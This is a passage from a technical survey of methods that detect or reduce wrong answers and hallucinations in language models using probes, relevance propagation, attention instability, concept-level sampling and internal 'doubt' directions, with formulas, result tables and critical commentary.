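3. Train a separate linear probe on each group to predict the correct value from the activations.
4. Compare each group's average variance with the accuracy of its probe on questions held out from training.

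The study used six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters and six datasets covering historical figures, artworks, news and places. Probes were less accurate where answers varied more. The rank correlation between variance and probe accuracy ranged from −0.67 to −0.99 over 34 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. The other two had too little variation to test, because the largest models gave almost the same answer every time to questions about places in the United States.

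These are correlations between group averages, and neighbouring groups share many of their questions, which smooths the trend. They don't show how well one could predict the variation for a single question. The amount of training data about each person might also explain the pattern. The training data contains more about Washington than about an obscure official, so the model answers questions about Washington more consistently, and a probe can recover the date from its activations.

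To look for a shared mechanism, Wang and colleagues applied AttnLRP, which sends relevance through attention weights as well as values. They propagated relevance from the answer back to the residual stream vector at one layer and ranked its components by relevance. They kept the top-ranked components, set the rest to zero, and measured how well a probe could still predict the correct value. With Llama 3.1 8B and the historical figures, the probe predicted about as well from the top 30% of components as from the whole vector. When they trained a new probe on the reduced vectors, the top 20% was enough. The components that mattered for the model's answer also contained most of what the probe needed.

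They repeated the test on three sets of 5,000 questions with low, medium and high variance. Keeping 20% of the components was enough to restore the probe's performance for consistent answers, while uncertain answers required about 40%. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 components per position, so these percentages correspond to about 820 and 1,640 components. On a measure that used only the order of the predicted values, 5% and 10% were enough.

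Wang and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because different answers to the same question draw on different components. If a model sometimes answers 1796 and sometimes 1799, more components would matter overall than if it always answered 1799. They also argue theoretically that a linear probe makes larger errors when more components are important, because it has more to learn from the same number of examples.

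But the experiment measures how many components the probe needs, not how widely relevance is spread. When answers vary, more of them are likely to be wrong. For a wrong answer, AttnLRP ranks components by how much they contributed to the wrong year, while the probe has to predict the right one. The probe might need more components because the ranking is less useful for predicting the right year, even if relevance is as concentrated as it is for consistent answers.

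The study did not test relevance spread as a detector. That would require one number per answer, such as the effective number of relevant components:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i |R_i|\big)^2}{\sum_i R_i^2}$$

This number is 4 if four components have relevances of 1 each, and 1 if one component has a relevance of 4 and the others have none. We could compute an AUROC for predicting wrong answers from it, and compare that with the AUROC of the answer's own probability, which is available without a backward pass. Even if the average number of components differed by a factor of two between right and wrong answers, the two groups could still overlap heavily.

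### Whether confidence has its own circuitry

If a model computed its confidence in components separate from those that produce its answers, researchers might be able to find those components and use them as an independent signal of error. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for such a separation in eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters.

They needed a measure of confidence that they could track while changing the model. For each question, they sampled 32 answers and recorded the proportion that were correct. They trained a probe to predict this proportion from the last layer's activations at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. The probe's output estimates the probability that the model knows the answer.

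The researchers used causal tracing, which runs the model three times. The clean run uses the original question. The corrupted run replaces the embeddings of the subject, such as a person's name, with zeros. The restored run starts from the corrupted question but puts back the clean activations at one layer and position. If this brings back the correct answer, the restored activations carry information needed for that answer.

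Let $m$ be the probability of the correct answer's first token and $p$ the probe's confidence. If the same parts of the model produce both, restoring a location should bring both back to the same degree:

$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose corruption lowers the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, and restoring one location raises it halfway back, to 0.5. If corruption also lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.3, restoring that location should raise it halfway too, to 0.6.

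On a random sample of 100 factual questions, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variation between locations in most cases. Teplica and colleagues also switched off whole attention and feed-forward blocks one at a time. Blocks that affected accuracy tended to affect the probe too, and the relation was stronger than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. However, it was weaker than in the first experiment, explaining a median of 33% of the variation. In a third experiment, they switched off random sets of blocks together, and the effects on accuracy and on the probe were correlated in all but one case.

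One exception was the question of who owns Google Street View. Restoring the word "Google" raised the probe's confidence but pushed the probability of the correct answer, also "Google", below its level for the corrupted question. The researchers often saw this when the answer appeared in the question, and suggest that the model suppresses recent input words, which keeps it from copying them by mistake.

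The results make a separate confidence circuit unlikely for factual recall, but they don't show that the components are identical. The probe reads the last layer, so almost anything that disrupts the path to the answer will also disrupt the probe. The tracing experiment also left out questions where the correct answer had a probability of 5% or less. This excludes confident errors, where a detector would be most useful.

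Shared components may explain some of those errors. When the probe was confident about a wrong answer, Teplica and colleagues found signs that it was following the path of the model's preferred token. If retrieving the wrong fact also produces the confidence in it, a score based on internal activations can reflect the same mistake. Damaging the model could raise the probe's confidence but rarely improved the model's answers.

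### Attributions that change between samples

An attribution can also vary from one sampled answer to the next, and *RePPL* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2025) uses this variation to predict wrong answers. The method resembles CovLRP, except that CovLRP compares relevance across several models, while *RePPL* uses several answers from one model.

RePPL samples ten answers to a question. For each one, it averages the attention weights over all layers and heads, then computes how much attention the answer's tokens paid to each token $i$ of the prompt. The instability of a prompt token is the standard deviation of this number over the ten samples, divided by its mean. With the recommended settings, the inner score is

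$$\text{Inner} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log(1 + r_i), \qquad r_i = \frac{\text{std}(a_i)}{\text{mean}(a_i)}$$

where $a_i$ is the attention to token $i$ and $n$ is the number of prompt tokens. If a token got 2% of the attention in one sample and 6% in another, the mean would be 4%, the standard deviation 2% and $r_i$ 0.5, so the token would contribute $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. A token that got the same attention every time would contribute nothing.

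The outer score comes from the model's main answer, which it generates by always choosing the most likely token. It adds up the negative log-probabilities $-\log p_g$ of the answer's tokens and divides the sum by the average length $\bar{S}$ of the sampled answers:

$$\text{Outer} = -\frac{1}{\bar{S}} \sum_g \log p_g$$

Ordinary perplexity scores divide by the main answer's own length. Huang and colleagues instead divide by the average length of the sampled answers, because they noticed that the main answer was usually shorter than the samples when it was correct but about equally long when it was wrong. If a three-token answer has a sum of 1.2 and the samples average six tokens, the outer score is 0.2 instead of 0.4. RePPL adds a small constant to the inner score and multiplies it by the outer one. A large result means the answer is probably wrong.

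The researchers tested the method on four question-answering datasets, two of which supplied a passage with each question. They counted an answer as wrong if its embedding was too far from the reference answer's embedding. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for all four datasets together.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the main answer | 73.9 | 80.6 | 78.0 |
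| Semantic entropy | 73.9 | 74.5 | 69.3 |
| EigenScore | 78.2 | 82.5 | 81.6 |
| RePPL | 83.6 | 83.7 | 82.5 |

EigenScore measures how far apart the sampled answers are in the model's internal representations. RePPL outperforms it by a large margin on Llama and a small one on the two Qwen models. Averaged over separate datasets, RePPL scored 81.3% and EigenScore 79.5%. The figures for semantic entropy may be too low, because the paper's formula averages the entropies within clusters of answers, while the standard method takes the entropy over the clusters.

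One score alone gives most of the performance of the two combined. With Qwen 2.5 7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the outer score alone reached 84.1%, and adding the inner score raised it to 84.6%. The gain was larger on CoQA, a set of conversations about passages, where adding the inner score raised the result from 78.2% to 83.5%. The inner score alone reached 83.2% there, so the instability of attention is clearly informative. But attention would change between samples whenever the answers changed, so the inner score may mostly be another measure of how much the answers vary.

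Trained probes did better than RePPL in most comparisons. With Llama, and with correctness measured by word overlap, two probes scored 88.2% and 88.6% on the combined datasets, compared with 82.8% for RePPL. Unlike RePPL, the probes needed labelled training examples from the same datasets.

Huang and colleagues also present the scores of individual tokens as an explanation of which words trigger errors. To test this, they discarded the lowest scores and checked whether the rest could still detect wrong answers. Discarding 75% of the inner scores lowered the AUROC on TriviaQA only from 79.7% to 78.6%. They conclude that the method finds the words responsible and that the alternatives don't, because their performance dropped erratically. Yet one alternative, which takes the maximum attention over layers and heads, dropped only from 62.6% to 62.4%.

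A few high scores are evidently enough for detection, but this doesn't show that the highlighted words caused the error. To test this, we would have to change the words and see whether the answers became more consistent or more often correct. The scores also come from attention weights alone, so they have the same limits as attention rollout. Huang and colleagues chose attention over methods such as AttnLRP to save compute, and they describe the resulting explanations as coarse.

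### Unsupported statements about images and sounds

A language model that accepts images or audio converts them into tokens and processes them along with the text. It can then describe a chair that isn't in the picture because chairs often appear in similar rooms. If the model relied on its knowledge of rooms instead of on the picture, the image tokens should have little relevance. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* measures this with AttnLRP as the image or audio tokens' share of the total relevance:

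$$\text{Share} = \frac{\Phi_{\text{perceptual}}}{\Phi_{\text{perceptual}} + \Phi_{\text{text}}}$$

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older image model, this share averaged only 0.10 in a sample of 100 questions. For Qwen2-Audio-7B it was 0.34.

The researchers then used relevance to change the output, with a method called LIME that is unrelated to the older attribution method of the same name. Before the model chooses each token, LIME makes small changes to the keys and values in every attention layer. It adjusts these changes in seven steps of gradient descent to increase the relevance of the image or audio tokens, while a penalty keeps the next-token probabilities close to the original ones. It discards the changes once the model has chosen the token.

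In the main test, LLaVA was asked whether a given object was in a photograph. In another, it described an image in detail, and the test counted the sentences that mentioned an object not in the image. The table compares the relevance method with the two strongest alternatives, which also change the model's internal representations while it generates text. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Correct yes-or-no answers | Sentences with an invented object | Real objects mentioned |
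|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, unchanged | 79.8 | 52.0 | 75.2 |
| MemVR | 86.9 | 46.6 | 80.8 |
| V-ITI | 87.0 | 46.1 | 80.4 |
| Relevance method | 87.9 | 42.7 | 72.0 |

The relevance method had the fewest invented objects, but its descriptions also mentioned fewer real ones, so part of the improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects overall. This can't explain the result for the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the share of sentences with invented objects fell from 25.6% to 21.2% while the share of real objects mentioned rose slightly, from 55.1% to 56.5%.

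The gains on audio varied in size. When Qwen2-Audio had to decide whether a recording contained a given sound, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 63.4% if the absent sounds were chosen at random, but only from 50.1% to 53.1% if they were sounds that often occur with those in the recording.

A further experiment tested whether the direction of the change mattered. On questions about objects that were present, the researchers compared several versions of the method with the same optimization settings:

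| Change in relevance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2% |
| More on random tokens | 83.4% |
| More on all image tokens | 90.4% |
| Less on all image tokens | 82.7% |
| More on the object's own region | 92.1% |
| Less on the object's own region | 79.8% |

Random changes had almost no effect, and reducing relevance in the object's region did more harm than reducing it across the whole image. This is good evidence that relevance located something the answer depended on. However, "yes" was the correct answer to every question in this experiment, so anything that made the model answer "yes" more often would also have improved the result. The main test guards against this because it includes questions about absent objects.

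The same limitation affects the paper's link between relevance and individual errors. In the sample of 100 images, the image's share of relevance rose by an average of 0.121 for the 23 answers the method corrected and 0.031 for the 11 that stayed wrong. The paper calls all these errors hallucinations, but every object in the sample was present, so the model had denied seeing real objects rather than inventing them.

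These figures also measure how much relevance moved during the intervention, but they don't show whether a low share of relevance beforehand predicts an unsupported statement. Testing that would require an AUROC for the unchanged model. The right share also depends on the question, which would make a detector harder to build. For example, the answer to a question about a car's color should draw much more heavily on the image than the answer to a question about the year its maker was founded.

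### Scoring the concepts in sampled answers

A long answer may combine one reliable statement with several doubtful ones, and a single score for the whole answer can't show which are doubtful. *CLUE*, by Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024; a different group from the one that studied probes), scores each statement separately. Here, a "concept" is a short phrase that summarises part of an answer, such as "Apple's establishment in 1976", not a unit inside the model.

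CLUE samples five answers from a model, and a language model lists the concepts in each. It then merges phrases that mean almost the same. A classifier estimates the probability $s_{ij}$ that answer $i$ implies concept $j$, and the uncertainty of the concept is the average negative logarithm over the $N$ answers:

$$U(c_j) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log s_{ij}$$

If four of five answers imply a concept with a probability of 0.9 and the fifth with a probability of 0.01, the concept's uncertainty is about 1.0. If only one answer implies it with a probability of 0.9 and the other four with a probability of 0.01, the uncertainty is about 3.7. The formula gives the same result whether those four answers contradict the concept or just don't mention it.

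In the paper's own example, a true statement received the highest uncertainty score. When the researchers asked who founded Apple, the names of the three founders scored 0.004, while the statement that one of them, Ronald Wayne, sold his stake scored 7.965 because few of the sampled answers included it. CLUE correctly measured the variation among answers, but a user who took the score as a warning of an error would have been misled.

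Wang and colleagues tested the scores on GPT-3.5's answers to questions from three datasets. The average AUROC for detecting hallucinated concepts was 86.7% to 88.1%, compared with 66.1% to 76.1% when they used the classifier without sampling. They labeled a concept as a hallucination if the reference answer didn't imply it, so a true detail missing from a one-sentence reference would count as an error. They used the same classifier for the labels and the uncertainty scores, which may have raised the agreement between them. They also left out concepts with intermediate label scores.

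In a human study, five raters judged each of 100 examples. In 91% of cases, the concept that CLUE scored as less certain was also the one that most raters found less relevant to the question. SelfCheckGPT, which scores whole sentences, matched the raters' choice between two sentences in 58% of cases. The raters judged relevance, so the study doesn't test whether the uncertain concepts were false.

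CLUE needs only the text of the answers, so it works on models whose internals are hidden. It can show which statement in an answer is unstable, but not whether the cause is ambiguity, missing knowledge or a choice of what to include.

### Reading doubt from internal directions

U-Space, the method that Braun and colleagues use to map four kinds of doubt in a model's written reasoning, also produces a single score for predicting wrong answers. It needs only one response and no examples labelled right or wrong. The score takes four steps to compute:

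1. **Choose anchor words.** Two published lists supply 61 words that express doubt and 348 that express certainty. A separate model sorts them into ambiguity ("unclear"), incompleteness ("unknown"), conflicting evidence ("contradictory") and general uncertainty ("dubious").
2. **Build the directions.** The J-lens averages the Jacobian, a matrix that records how small changes in a middle layer affect the last layer, over many ordinary texts. Multiplying a word's output direction by the transpose of this average gives the middle-layer direction that tends to raise the word's logit. The word directions then combine into one direction per kind of doubt, doubt minus certainty, with all four at right angles.
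3. **Read the model's state.** They take the residual stream vector at the token that ends the model's reasoning and measure how far it points along each of the four directions.
4. **Multiply by entropy.** They combine these four numbers into one and multiply it by the average predictive entropy over the reasoning.

Let $\hat{\alpha}_c$ be the reading for kind of doubt $c$, after rescaling the four readings so that their squares add up to 1. The alignment with doubt and the final score are

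$$A = \sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{4} \log^2\!\big(1 + e^{2\hat{\alpha}_c}\big)}, \qquad S = A \, \bar{H}$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy. If all four readings are equal and positive, each is 0.5 and $A$ is about 2.63, its maximum. If all are equal and negative, $A$ is about 0.63, its minimum. A response with an entropy of 0.3 and the maximum alignment would therefore score 0.79, while one with a higher entropy of 0.5 and the minimum alignment would score 0.31.

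The rescaling removes information about the readings' strength. A vector that points weakly towards doubt gets the same $A$ as one that points strongly towards it if their four readings are in the same proportions. The alignment measures the balance between doubt and certainty rather than the amount of either, and the entropy is the only part of the score that can fall to zero.

Braun and colleagues checked whether the four categories correspond to anything in the model by comparing prompts that induced a kind of doubt with similar prompts that didn't. None of the prompts named the category, but the difference between the internal vectors matched words such as "ambiguity" for ambiguous prompts and "controversial" for conflicting evidence. They also tested a much simpler score, the number of different doubt words in the model's written reasoning. Its AUROC was only 55.9% to 63.4%, so the internal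 vectors contain information that the choice of words doesn't reveal.

### Allowing for the length of the reasoning

Reasoning models often write more before a wrong answer, perhaps because they spend longer on hard problems. So an uncertainty score that grows with length can predict errors even if it measures nothing else about the model. Braun and colleagues therefore included the number of tokens as a separate score.

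They tested Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion and Magistral Small on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. One benchmark covered trivia, one covered olympiad mathematics and two covered many academic fields. To control for response length, they sorted the responses into ten groups by number of tokens, calculated the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. The table gives averages over the three models.

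| Score | All answers | Answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 68.6% | 52.4% |
| Predictive entropy | 67.3% | 65.9% |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 67.8% | 66.0% |
| TokUR, five passes | 69.6% | 60.2% |
| Doubt directions without entropy | – | 66.9% |
| U-Space score | 71.1% | 69.2% |

Without length control, counting tokens beat both predictive entropy and semantic entropy. TokUR, which makes small random changes to the model's weights, did slightly better than the token count. Among answers of similar length, however, TokUR dropped by 9.4 points and fell well below both kinds of entropy. The U-Space score lost only about 2 points and had the highest AUROC for each of the three models.

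Whether to control for length depends on the purpose. A user who wants to catch errors can easily count tokens, so the fair comparison is 71.1% against 68.6%, a gain of 2.5 points. The length-controlled figures are better for judging whether the doubt directions contain information of their own. Adding the directions to entropy raised the AUROC from 65.9% to 69.2%, which shows that they do. The gain ranged from about 2 points for Gemma and Qwen to almost 6 for Magistral. Entropy alone was better than the directions alone for Qwen, but much worse for Magistral.

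A predictor with an AUROC of 71.1% still ranks nearly three in ten pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order. The study also left out responses that exceeded the token limit or had no readable answer. Many of these were probably failures, and the token count would have flagged the ones that ran too long.

Most of the choices in the method seem robust. The researchers always read the layer two-thirds of the way through the network instead of picking the best layer for each model. For Qwen, they also replaced the J-lens with the R-lens, which uses LRP rules to reduce errors in early layers, but this made little difference and did not improve the readings from those layers.

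### Steering and relevance

To test whether the doubt directions affect what a model writes, Braun and colleagues added them to the residual stream:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \lambda \, \|h\| \, u_c$$

Here $h$ is the original vector, $u_c$ is one of the four directions and $\lambda$ is the length of the added vector as a fraction of $h$'s length. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $h$ has length 50, the method adds a vector of length 5. In one set of examples, the method changed only the prompt's vectors, using one direction at a time, and the model then answered normally. In another, the method added the ambiguity direction during part of the model's reasoning, and the model lost confidence in that part.

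The effect is real, but less surprising given how the researchers built the directions. Each direction tends to raise the logits of words such as "unclear" and lower those of words such as "doubtless", so adding enough of it should produce hesitant text anyway. The same problem applies to the "candy" neuron in Phi-1.5. A stronger test would remove the direction from answers where the model was already uncertain, and check whether its confidence rose more than it did when a random direction was removed.

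U-Space does not propagate relevance, although its Jacobian comes from gradients. It doesn't start from a target or divide an output among the parts of the model or the prompt. The averaged Jacobian describes the model's behavior on ordinary text, while LRP calculates its coefficients for the specific prompt. A high U-Space reading therefore doesn't show that the doubt contributed to the answer, or where in the prompt the doubt came from.

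None of these methods uses concept relevance propagation (CRP), which restricts relevance to chosen internal units, but it could in principle provide the missing link. Take the difference between two answers' logits as the target, and let $\rho$ be the vector of coefficients by which LRP multiplies $h$ to get the relevance of each component. The relevance that passes through a doubt direction $u_c$ is then

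$$R_c = (h \cdot u_c)(\rho \cdot u_c)$$

If the vector's reading along the direction is 2 and the coefficient along it is −0.4, they multiply to a relevance of −0.8, so this kind of doubt lowered the preferred answer's lead by 0.8. LRP could then divide the −0.8 among the words of the prompt. Because the four directions are at right angles to each other, their relevances and that of the rest of the vector add up to the vector's total relevance.

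Such a score would need two tests. We could test whether it predicts errors by comparing its AUROC with those of entropy and token count among answers of similar length. To test whether it also explains the doubt, we could rewrite the highlighted words to resolve a contradiction and check whether both the reading and the variation among the model's answers fall.
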